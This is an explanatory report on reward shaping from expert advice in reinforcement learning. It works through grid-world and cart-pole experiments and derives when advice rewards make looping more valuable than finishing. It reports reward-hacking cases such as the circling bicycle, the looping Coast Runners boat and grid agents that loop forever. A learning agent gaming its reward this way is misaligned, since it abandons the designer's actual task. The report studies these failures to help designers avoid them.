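# Expert Advice as a Shaping Reward: Faster Early Learning and the Risk of a Suboptimal Policy

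## Background: learning from reward, expert advice and two test tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A designer writes a function that assigns rewards to what happens, and the agent has to find out from these rewards, without being shown the right actions, which actions bring the most reward in the long run. This can take a very long time when non-zero rewards are rare. One remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer gives the agent extra reward during training for behaviour that looks like progress. An expert's rule of thumb, such as "in this maze, head right and down", is a convenient basis for this extra reward.

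The extra reward often makes the early part of training faster. It also changes the total that the agent maximises, so an agent can finish training with behaviour that earns plenty of extra reward but does the task badly. Two papers examine whether a designer can get the speed without that risk. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, described a method that accepts any expert rule, reported faster learning with it, and gave a proof that the best behaviour stays the same. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof and, using the method, trained agents that settled on the wrong behaviour.

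### How an agent learns from reward

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability $T(s,a,s')$ that depends only on $s$ and $a$. This move is called a transition, and the agent receives a number for it, the base reward $R(s,a)$. The base reward defines the task and is the only measure of the agent's behaviour after training.

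An agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid. The state is the agent's cell, the actions are the four moves (up, down, left, right), and the base reward is 1 for the move that reaches the bottom right corner and 0 for every other move. Without discounting, a fast agent and a slow one would earn the same reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, favours the fast one by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$. The shortest route has 38 moves, so with γ = 0.99 the final reward is worth $0.99^{37}$, or about 0.69, to an agent about to make its first move. For an agent that takes 100 moves, it is worth about 0.37.

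A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its action value,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\dots\big],$$

is the discounted base reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows π from then on. Here $r_0$ is the base reward for that first action, and $r_k$ is the one that arrives $k$ steps later. The highest value that any policy achieves for a state and action is $Q^*(s,a)$, and an optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest $Q^*$. In the cell just left of the goal, for instance, $Q^*$ is 1 for "right". For "left" it is $0.99^2$, about 0.98, because the agent steps away and then needs two more moves. The gap between the best action and a plainly wrong one is only 0.02, which is worth remembering when advice rewards of a full point come in below.

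The agent does not know $Q^*$ and has to estimate it. Both papers use Sarsa, an algorithm whose name lists what goes into each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After every step the agent corrects its estimate for the state and action it has just left behind:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[R(s,a)+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It subtracts the old estimate from a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.05, and the agent reaches the goal from the left for the first time, earning a reward of 1. The episode ends there, so the next estimate is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The estimate for "right" in the cell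 left of the goal therefore rises from 0 to 0.05.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would keep repeating whichever action happened to be rewarded first, even if another were better. The common solution is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes the highest-estimate action 92.5% of the time (90% plus a quarter of the 10% random choices) and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

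In problems small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for each state and action, Sarsa's estimates are guaranteed to converge to $Q^*$ and its policy to become optimal, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α and ε shrink at suitable rates. The agent can therefore learn an optimal policy without an expert, and advice can only help it learn faster.

### Sparse rewards and expert advice

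Learning can take a long time. In the grid, every reward is 0 until the agent first reaches the goal. Every estimate is also 0, so every temporal-difference error is 0, and the agent may make thousands of moves without learning anything from them. The first success changes only the estimate for the final move, which rises to 0.05. When the agent next enters that cell from the left and chooses "right" again, the error for the earlier move is 0 + 0.99 × 0.05 − 0 = 0.0495, and the estimate for that move rises to about 0.0025. Its true value is 0.99. On a direct route, credit moves back one cell per success, so it takes 38 successes to raise the estimate for the opening move above 0. Rewards this rare and late are called sparse rewards. Larger problems can require enormous amounts of experience. Behboudian and colleagues give the example of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota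 2, which went through 180 years' worth of play for each day of training.

A person looking at the grid can see at once that the agent should move right and down. This is a heuristic, a rule that usually helps and that its author can state without working out any action values. An advice reward, $R_{adv}$, gives the agent a fixed amount $c$ whenever its action agrees with the heuristic, and nothing otherwise. The shaping reward $F$ is whatever the designer adds to the base reward $R$ during training, so the agent learns from $R + F$. The simplest choice is to add the advice reward unchanged, $F = R_{adv}$, which this report calls plain advice. With $c = 1$, a step to the right in the middle of the grid gives a reward of 0 + 1 = 1, and the last step into the goal gives 1 + 1 = 2.

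This differs from giving the agent demonstrations to copy. With demonstrations, the expert performs the task and the agent learns to predict the expert's action in each state, much as an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. The expert has to be able to do the task, and an agent that only copies has no means of becoming better than the expert. For an advice reward, the expert needs only an opinion about single actions, and the agent can still go against the advice wherever the base reward makes that worthwhile. But an agent that learns on $R + F$, unlike one that copies, gains extra reward each time it repeats an approved action. The field's standard example of this danger is a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers had rewarded it for driving towards the goal.

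The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found in the 1930s that to train a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement toward the lever, since the rat might take very long to press it by accident. Harutyunyan and colleagues begin by comparing this rat with an agent that receives its only reward after the fact. The comparison is loose because an animal trainer stops rewarding early approximations as the animal improves. In reinforcement learning, "shaping" has come to mean adding $F$ to the base reward, and under plain advice the agent keeps receiving the same amount for the same action from the first episode to the last.

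### The grid world and its advice

The grid is the first of the two tasks on which both papers test their methods. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and it ends when the agent reaches the far corner or after 10,000 steps. The advice gives $c = 1$ for "right" and for "down" in every cell. Harutyunyan and colleagues used γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and a learning rate that decayed from 0.05, and they averaged 50 independent runs of 100 episodes each. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings. The measure is the number of steps per episode, where fewer is better and the minimum is 38.

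Every shortest route consists of 19 moves right and 19 moves down in some order, so an agent on an optimal route collects advice reward on every move. The heuristic is very accurate, but it rewards only the direction of a move, regardless of where it leads, and doesn't penalize "left" or "up". Along the right-hand edge, it still rewards "right", even though that move brings the agent no closer to the goal.

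### Cart-pole and its advice

The second task, cart-pole, is a standard control problem that goes back to work by Donald Michie and Roger Chambers in 1968. A pole stands on a cart that runs along a track, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right at each step. The state consists of four continuous numbers: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. Longer episodes are better here, unlike in the grid, so a rising learning curve means the agent is improving on cart-pole but getting worse in the grid.

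A table cannot hold a separate estimate for each of infinitely many states, so both papers use tile coding, which lays several overlapping coarse grids over the state space and computes each estimate by summing one learned weight from each grid. They also replace plain Sarsa with Sarsa(λ), which uses each temporal-difference error to update the estimates for recent steps as well as the latest one. The convergence guarantee for the table-based algorithm does not automatically apply to this kind of learner, so on cart-pole a policy has to be judged by its performance.

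The agent receives an advice reward of $c = 0.1$ when it pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans, which helps right the pole by moving the cart back under it. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that an outside observer can easily see which way the pole leans, whereas a reward based on its exact angle would require precise information about the state that an observer would struggle to provide.

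The two papers use the same advice on slightly different versions of the cart-pole task. For their 2020 experiments, Behboudian and colleagues used CartPole-v0, a ready-made version from the OpenAI Gym collection of test problems, and they warn that their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| | 2015 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of the track | Soft; the cart does not crash and the episode goes on | The episode ends if the cart passes them |
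| Longest possible episode | 10,000 steps | 200 steps |
| Base reward | A penalty when the pole falls, 0 otherwise | +1 for each step in balance, 0 when the pole falls |
| Advice reward for pushing towards the lean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.4 to 0.99, depending on the learner | 1 |

A score of 200 steps is thus perfect in the 2020 version but only 2% of the maximum in the 2015 version. The size of the advice reward relative to the base reward also differs. In the 2020 version, each step in balance earns 1 from the base reward and at most 0.1 from the advice, so over a full episode the advice can add at most 20 points to the base reward's 200. In the 2015 version, a step in balance earns nothing from the base reward, so the advice, again at most 0.1 per step, is the only reward the agent receives until the pole falls.

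The edges of the track probably matter as well, because the advice ignores the cart's position. An agent that moves the cart the way the pole leans can drift to one side. Under the 2015 rules it can continue from there, but under the 2020 rules the drift can end the episode with the pole still upright.

### Three goals for a method that uses advice

Behboudian and colleagues set out three properties that an ideal shaping method would have:

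1. It can take an arbitrary reward function as advice.
2. It leaves the optimal policy unchanged.
3. It speeds up learning when the advice is good.

The first goal is for the expert's convenience, since a method that meets it accepts the rule "push towards the lean" as the expert would naturally put it. A safe form of shaping already existed, but it requires the expert to supply a potential, which gives each state a number that the method uses to compute the shaping reward. The expert's rule is not in that form.

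The second goal is policy invariance, whatever the quality of the advice. A mistaken or even hostile expert may slow the agent's learning, but the agent should still finish training with a policy that earns as much base reward as any other. A policy that earns less is suboptimal, however much shaped reward it collects.

Only the third goal depends on whether the advice is good. The 2020 paper counts advice as good if one would expect it to help, for example because it rewards optimal actions more often than other actions. Such advice can still be wrong in some states.

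Meeting all three goals at once is hard, though some are easy to meet separately. Plain advice satisfies the first by construction and often the third. An agent that ignores its expert satisfies the second but gains nothing from the advice. Researchers have continued to pursue the combination since, and *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) addresses the same three goals.

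The second and third goals also need different evidence. Speed shows in the early episodes of a learning curve. Policy invariance concerns final performance, which is the base reward the agent earns once learning has levelled off. An experiment with good advice is a weak test of policy invariance. In the grid and cart-pole tasks, the advice mostly favours actions that help with the task, so an agent could do well on both using a method that would teach it a suboptimal policy if the expert were worse.

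## How an advice reward makes early learning faster

An advice reward can speed up learning in three ways. The agent explores in a better direction, it finds out sooner which of its actions were good, and it may not need to look as far ahead. These effects usually occur together, and a faster-rising learning curve doesn't show which of them caused the speedup. They are easier to tell apart by working through the arithmetic of single updates.

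### The first updates in the grid

Without advice, all estimates in the grid stay at 0 until the first success, so an agent that breaks ties at random moves at random. It takes about 3,100 moves on average to get from one corner to the opposite one.

With plain advice and $c = 1$, the agent learns from its first approved move. Suppose it goes right from the starting cell. The reward is 0 + 1, the estimate for the next state and action is still 0, and the error is 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 1. The estimate for "right" in the starting cell rises to 0.05 while the other three stay at 0. The next time the agent is in this cell, it goes right with probability 92.5%, up from 25%.

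Now suppose the agent makes two trips along the same direct route of 38 moves. Its estimates develop as follows:

| Estimate for | No advice, trip 1 | No advice, trip 2 | Plain advice, trip 1 | Plain advice, trip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| Next-to-last move | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| Final move | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.10 | 0.195 |

With advice, all 38 moves have a positive estimate after one trip, rather than after 38 successes. On the second trip, the error for the opening move is 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9995, so that move's estimate rises by almost another 0.05.

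In the table, the agent happens to take the direct route. If it instead goes right from the starting cell and then left, it returns to the starting cell, where "right" has an estimate of 0.05. The error for "left" is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.05 − 0 = 0.0495, which raises its estimate to about 0.0025. Even this small estimate makes "left" the agent's preferred move in the second cell, because the other three moves there still have estimates of 0. Going back and forth between the two cells is a reward cycle, a loop that collects advice reward without completing the task. In the 2015 grid experiment, agents with plain advice got worse as training went on, so the evidence that plain advice speeds up learning has to come from cart-pole.

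### Exploring in a better direction

An agent that prefers right and down in every cell and explores ε-greedily with ε = 0.1 makes 95% of its moves in an approved direction. If we ignore the walls, it advances 0.9 cells per move on average and reaches the goal in about 42 moves. It therefore receives the base reward much earlier and much more often than the random walker.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates the effect of exploration from other effects by proving bounds for one learning algorithm on a chain of states, whose size is set by two numbers, $n_1$ and $n_2$. With the base reward alone, the algorithm needs an expected amount of experience of at least $2^{n_1}-1$. A bonus for exploring reduces this to $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$. Adding a shaping reward, which identifies the right actions after the agent's first success, reduces it to at most $n_1+n_2+2$. For $n_1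 = n_2 = 10$, the three figures are 1,023, 220 and 22. The exploration bonus removes the exponential growth, and the shaping reward reduces the experience needed by a further factor of $n_1$, because one success is then enough. An expert's rule can help both with exploring and with identifying the right actions, because it is available before any success.

Even a good exploration algorithm may have to visit every state at least once if it has no information about where the reward is. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of this search a hint can avoid. They started from UCBVI, which counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus for the rarely tried ones. Their version also receives $\tilde V(s)$, a rough guess at the highest total reward obtainable from each state. It uses the guess to scale the bonus and caps its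 own value estimate for each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$, where $\beta \ge 1$ allows for guesses that are too low.

The cap lets the algorithm rule out some actions and states. If an action's immediate reward plus the cap on the next state is less than the agent could earn by doing something else, the action cannot be optimal, and the algorithm soon stops choosing it. It also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, the total reward lost relative to an optimal policy. The bound's leading term grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. If the hint rules out half the states, this term falls by 29%, which means the agent needs half as many episodes to bring its average loss down to a given level.

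The theorem requires a finite set of states, episodes of fixed length, rewards between 0 and 1, and states that can each occur at only one time step. The cap must also never be lower than the true optimal value. The hint affects only the bonus and the cap, and the agent still maximises the base reward, so the result doesn't directly apply to plain advice.

In their maze simulations, Gupta and colleagues produced the guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, which requires solving the maze first. Learning sped up most in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and one whole side is irrelevant, and much less in a single corridor, where there is only one way to go. The 20 by 20 grid is like the single corridor. The agent starts in the top left corner and can reach every cell by moving right and down, so ruling out "left" and "up" removes no cells from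 the search. If the agent started in the middle, ruling out those moves would remove about three quarters of the cells.

A hint also has to direct the agent along a usable path. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with a small field of view to cross a 9 by 9 grid containing a line of lava with a single gap. One group received shaping rewards based on the length of the shortest path through the gap, and another on the straight-line distance to the goal. Both kinds of shaping were potential-based, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The path-based rewards led to faster learning than no shaping, while the straight-line rewards made no detectable difference. They also tried a bonus that rewarded every step nearer the goal without penalizing steps away from it, which is close to how plain advice works in the grid. None of the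 20 runs with this bonus learned the task.

### Finding out sooner which actions were good

When a reward arrives after many actions, the agent must work out which ones led to it. An advice reward arrives with the action it refers to. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) tested how much this timing matters by varying the delay while keeping the guidance the same. Their agent had about 30 actions per episode to move a simulated two-legged walker as far as possible. They took a shaping reward that had worked well in their earlier research and gave it to the agent after every action, or as an average after every 5 or every 15 actions.

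| Shaping reward paid | Episodes until the average distance first reached 11 m |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Each figure comes from a learning curve averaged over ten runs. The three shaped versions used the same knowledge, but learning took more than three times as long with the longest delay as with the shortest. Expert advice that arrives late, or only as an overall score at the end of an attempt, should therefore help less.

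The reward horizon, a term from Laud and DeJong, is the number of decisions an agent has to make before it gets accurate feedback. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of $H$ if the agent can find the best first action, from any state that an optimal policy visits, by considering only the next $H$ actions. The random variation in the rewards must also be small enough for a reasonable number of trials to reveal which option is best. In the grid, the agent has $4^H$ sequences of $H$ moves to compare, which is 4 for a horizon of 1, 1,024 for 5, and about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ for 38.

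They prove that a purpose-built algorithm's learning time grows exponentially with the reward horizon and depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, not on the total number of states. The proof assumes bounded rewards and episodes of limited length that all start in the same state. The algorithm explicitly tries every short policy, which Sarsa does not do. The walker used an ordinary learning algorithm, so that experiment extends the idea beyond what the proof covers. The result also applies to whatever rewards the agent receives, so if the advice has changed which policy earns the most, the algorithm quickly learns the wrong one.

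Many current methods adjust the policy directly using an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action was than the average action in that state. With sparse rewards, this estimate is close to zero or mostly noise early in training. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) adds a guidance term to the advantage, derived partly from a language model's suggestions, and fades it out as training proceeds. The paper proves that when the advantage is near zero, the policy update is at least as large as the weighted guidance update, minus a small error. The guarantee requires bounded terms and suitable weights, and it helps only where the guidance update is non-zero. It covers the size of the update but not its direction, so bad guidance would also change the policy.

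Sarsa(λ) provides some of this help without an expert. With λ = 0.9, a first success along the direct route in the grid immediately raises the estimate for the opening move, though only to about 0.0007. The cart-pole learners in the 2015 experiment all used Sarsa(λ), so any gain from advice was in addition to this effect. But Sarsa(λ) can only spread a nonzero error, so in the grid the agent still has to reach the goal once. Better starting values can guide the agent before then, and Wiewiora (2003) showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to supplying them.

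### Looking less far ahead

A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon for a discount factor γ at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 5 steps for γ = 0.8. A shorter horizon makes learning easier, but an agent with sparse rewards can't ignore the future. With γ = 0, the unadvised agent in the grid would value all its moves equally except next to the goal. With plain advice, it would get an immediate reward of 1 for moving right or down and 0 for moving left or up, which is enough to choose a good move in the middle of the grid.

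Andrew Ng's doctoral thesis, *Shaping and Policy Search in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), formalizes this idea. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that Ng proved that a good potential shortens the reward horizon of the original problem. In the ideal case, the potential of each state is the highest value obtainable from it, and the shaped reward for an action equals its $Q^*$ minus the $Q^*$ of the best action in that state. This is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the cell just left of the goal, "right" gets 1 − 1 = 0 and "left" gets about 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. The theorem is about potentials, which do not include a fixed reward for every approved action.

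Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon deliberately. Their method takes a guess $h(s)$ at the long-term value of each state and trains the agent on a modified reward and a lower discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=R(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma.$$

The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the λ in Sarsa(λ). At λ = 1 the agent faces the original problem. At λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything after that.

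Their main theorem splits the agent's shortfall, meaning the difference between the optimal value and the value of its current policy, into two parts. One part, the regret, arises because the agent has not yet fully solved the modified problem. The other, the bias, arises because the modified problem is not the original one. Lowering λ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience, but it can increase the bias. If the guess is within $\epsilon$ of the optimal value in every state, after adding or subtracting the same constant everywhere, the bias is at most

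$$\frac{(1-\lambda\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon.$$

For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17 and the bound is about 35 times $\epsilon$. For λ = 0.5, the horizon is about 2 steps and the bound is 2,550 times $\epsilon$. The actual bias can be far smaller, but the bound guarantees little for a short horizon unless the guess is very accurate.

The analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor below 1 and a fixed guess about states. To keep the regret small, the learning algorithm must also do well in every state the agent visits, not only the starting state. Cheng and colleagues deal with the bias by raising λ towards 1 during training, so the agent ends up working on the original problem.

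The most important property of a guess is whether it ranks the states correctly. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues compared guesses taken from the values of two poor policies, one random and one short-sighted. The random policy earned less reward from the starting state, but its values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal ones. The agent found the optimal policy with λ at or below 0.5 when its guess came from the random policy, but failed at 0.5 when its guess came from the short-sighted one.

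They then tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with 30 runs for each setting. It generally sped up learning, although the gain on one task was minor and on another the agent may have settled on a worse solution. When they used the guesses for ordinary potential-based shaping and left the discount factor alone, the agent did worse than with no shaping. They suggest that this was because the scale of the rewards changed and the agent still had to solve the long-horizon problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the general point that proving that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged does not show that shaping helps.

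Plain advice may make a shorter horizon sufficient, but it does not lower the discount factor. The agent benefits from a shorter horizon only if the designer chooses one.

### The 2015 evidence from cart-pole

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared plain advice with no advice on cart-pole in 50 runs of 100 episodes each, with at most 10,000 steps per episode. They chose the best discount factor for each learner, 0.8 without advice and 0.99 with it, and also compared both learners at 0.8. The figures are the average number of steps the pole stayed up, with standard errors.

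| Discount factor | Part of training | No advice | Plain advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each | Last 10 episodes | 5,114.7 ± 188.7 | 9,511.0 ± 37.2 |
| Best for each | All 100 episodes | 3,121.8 ± 173.6 | 6,820.6 ± 265.3 |
| 0.8 for both | Last 10 episodes | 5,114.7 ± 165.4 | 6,357.1 ± 89.1 |
| 0.8 for both | All 100 episodes | 3,121.8 ± 481.3 | 3,405.2 ± 245.2 |

With the best discount factors, advice raised the result at the end of training by 86% and the average over the whole run by 118%. The whole-run average depends on both how fast the learner improves and the level it eventually reaches, so dividing it by the final result gives a rough measure of speed. This ratio was 61% without advice and 72% with it, which means the advised learner also got closer to its own final level earlier in the run.

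At the common discount factor of 0.8, the gain was 24% at the end but 9%, or 283 steps, over the whole run. The whole-run gain is less than one standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. (The paper gives two different standard errors for the unadvised learner at 0.8, but the gain is below one standard error with either.) Most of the advantage therefore depended on combining the advice with a discount factor of 0.99. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that paired tests on whole-run totals found significant differences between all the methods, but they don't say which discount factors the tests covered.

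This is better explained by the advice making it worthwhile to keep the pole up than by a shorter horizon. In this version of cart-pole, the advice is the agent's only reward until the pole falls. An endless series of approved pushes, at 0.1 each, is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.5 at 0.8. If the advice had helped by letting the agent look only a few steps ahead, a discount factor of 0.8 should have been enough. Harutyunyan and colleagues make a related point when they explain why plain advice worked better here than in the grid. They say that a reward cycle can be useful when the goal is to keep going.

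Some of the gain may therefore have come from receiving any reward at every step, rather than from the expert's knowledge of which way to push. A learner that received 0.1 for every step in balance, whichever way it pushed, would have helped separate these two causes, but the experiment did not include one.

With these settings, this learner kept the pole up for longer within 100 episodes when it received the advice reward. The unadvised learner might have caught up with more training, since its performance may not have levelled off after 100 episodes. We also can't tell from the figures which policy earns the most under $R + R_{adv}$. An agent can improve at balancing for 100 episodes while still learning towards a policy that collects more advice reward and balances less well.

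## How the same advice can change which policy is best

Training moves an agent toward the policy that collects the most training reward. In the grid, we can compute that policy exactly because we know every reward and transition.

### What the agent maximises

With plain advice, the agent receives $R(s,a)+R_{adv}(s,a)$ as a single number, so it cannot tell how much came from the task and how much from the expert. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, describes this as running the learning algorithm on a transformed Markov decision process that differs from the original only in its reward. Sarsa's convergence guarantee then applies to the transformed process, so the estimates converge to the optimal values for $R+R_{adv}$ and the policy becomes optimal for that sum.

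The value of any policy π under the sum splits into two parts:

$$V^{\pi}_{R+R_{adv}}(s)=V^{\pi}_{R}(s)+V^{\pi}_{adv}(s).$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{R}(s)$ is the discounted base reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows π, and $V^{\pi}_{adv}(s)$ is the discounted advice reward. A policy that does the task badly can therefore have the highest total value if its extra advice reward outweighs the base reward it loses.

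### The grid, worked in full

We calculated these figures from the definition of the grid task, not from either of the two papers that used it. We keep the usual settings, with γ = 0.99, but let the advice reward $c$ vary. Harutyunyan and colleagues do not specify what happens when the agent pushes against a wall, so we assume that it stays in its cell and still collects $c$ for an approved action.

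A direct route consists of 38 approved moves, and the last of them also earns the base reward. From the starting corner it is worth

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{37})+\gamma^{37}=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{38}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^{37}\approx 31.74\,c+0.69.$$

An agent that alternates between right and left collects $c$ on every other move, which is worth $c/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $50.3\,c$. An agent that walks right along the top edge and then keeps pushing against the right-hand wall collects $c$ on every move, which is worth $c/(1-\gamma)=100\,c$. (The limit of 10,000 steps per episode makes no practical difference, since discounting leaves almost nothing of a reward that far away.)

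| Policy, from the starting corner | Base reward only | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 0.1 | Total, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the goal | 0.69 | 32.4 | 3.86 | 1.007 |
| Right and left for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.03 | 0.503 |
| Pushing against the wall for ever | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.000 |

With an advice reward of $c = 1$, the agent earns about three times as much by never finishing as by taking the shortest route. Never finishing still earns more at $c = 0.1$. At $c = 0.01$, the shortest route earns more, but only by 0.007.

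To find the exact limit, take an agent that is $k$ moves from the goal. If it goes straight there, it earns $c(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)+\gamma^{k-1}$. If it makes approved moves for ever without finishing, it earns $c/(1-\gamma)$. The first amount minus the second is

$$\gamma^{k-1}\left[1-\frac{c\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The term $c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is the advice reward that the agent forgoes by ending the episode, and the 1 is what it gets in return. The bracket does not contain $k$, so the goal wins from every cell or from none. It wins only if

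$$c<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 0.0101.$$

Below this limit, the shortest route is also better than any detour, because a detour makes $k$ larger and shrinks the advantage of finishing. Above it, the agent's best policy is never to finish, even when next to the goal. With $c = 1$, an agent in the cell just left of the goal earns 2 by stepping right and ending the episode, but 100 by pushing down against the bottom wall forever.

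The experiments used an advice reward 99 times the limit. A designer could easily make this mistake, since rewards of 1 for a good move and 1 for reaching the goal look modest. The limit depends on the discount factor. It is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999, and with neither discounting nor a cap on episode length, any positive $c$ is too large. A designer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted therefore has to reduce the advice reward.

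The assumption about walls matters less. If pushing against a wall earned nothing, the best way to avoid finishing would be to walk to a cell next to the goal and then go back and forth. This is worth about $65.4\,c$ from the starting corner, so the limit on $c$ rises to about 0.0205, which is still far below an advice reward of 1.

A smaller $c$ barely weakens the guidance at the start. Until the agent first reaches the goal, advice is its only reward and all its estimates are proportional to $c$. With $c = 0.01$ it ranks its actions exactly as it would with $c = 1$, so it has the same preference for right and down and falls into the same loops. The difference comes with the first success, when the move into the goal earns 1.01 and other approved moves earn 0.01, compared with 2 and 1 when $c = 1$.

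### What happened in the 2015 grid experiment

Harutyunyan and colleagues included an agent with plain advice and $c = 1$ in their grid experiment. Its performance got worse over the 100 episodes, which they attribute to a positive reward cycle the agent discovered. They do not say whether the agent was going back and forth or pushing against a wall. Either would fit the calculation, since both are worth more than the direct route.

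The calculation also helps explain why the agent did not fail immediately. An endless loop has a high value, but the agent learns that value one update at a time. If it pushes against a wall $n$ times in a row at the initial learning rate of 0.05, its estimate for the push is $100\,(1-0.9995^n)$. This takes 41 pushes to pass 2, the most that the move into the goal can be worth, so finishing can still look like the better choice early in training. With more experience, the agent's estimates become more accurate and its performance on the task falls.

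This makes it hard to notice that the advice has changed which policy is best. A designer who sees an agent doing badly will often train it for longer, which in this case moves the agent further from the goal.

### The bicycle and other reward cycles

The grid experiment deliberately reproduced, on a small scale, a problem that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered by accident in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

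When the bicycle rides in a circle, it gets closer to a distant goal by the circle's diameter, 40 to 100 metres, during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. The agent could therefore collect a reward for covering the same ground on every lap. It had learned the hard part of the task, staying upright and steering, and used this skill to collect the extra reward.

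Klassen gives a small numerical version without discounting. Every ordinary move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move in the right direction. A move forward and back used to total −2, but now totals +1, because the forward move gives 2 and the backward move gives −1. However large the reward for the goal, the bicycle can always collect more by making another round trip first.

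The penalty for moving away from the goal must match the reward for moving closer, and potential-based shaping builds this into the reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lacked this form.

Other designers have rewarded events along the way to the goal, with the same result. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. The agent was meant to finish the race quickly, and it received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. This reward changed the best policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, back off and touch it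 again.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar worked out how much such a loop earns when the bonus depends on progress. Their bonus equals the increase in a potential Φ if a move increases it, and 0 otherwise. On any loop that returns to its starting point, the increases and decreases in Φ cancel. The bonus counts only the increases, so one lap earns

$$\tfrac12\sum_t\big|\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big|,$$

which is positive unless Φ is constant along the loop. In their 9 by 9 grid, a trip to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice, and earns up to 0.118. Repeated for ever with γ = 0.99, it is worth up to $0.118/(1-0.99^6)$, or about 2.0. The base reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

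None of the agents with this bonus learned the task, and they looped in at least 99.7% of test episodes. When an episode ran out of time, the bonuses totaled 11.0 to 11.5. A potential-based reward built from the same distances gave only 2.05 to 2.50. The experiment does not prove that looping was the best policy in every maze, since an agent on a direct route also collects some bonus. But both rewards used the same distance information, so that information cannot explain why the agents with the bonus always failed.

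A bonus that the agent can collect only once prevents this accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which route the agent prefers. Advice can also do harm without a loop, by leading the agent to a nearer but smaller reward.

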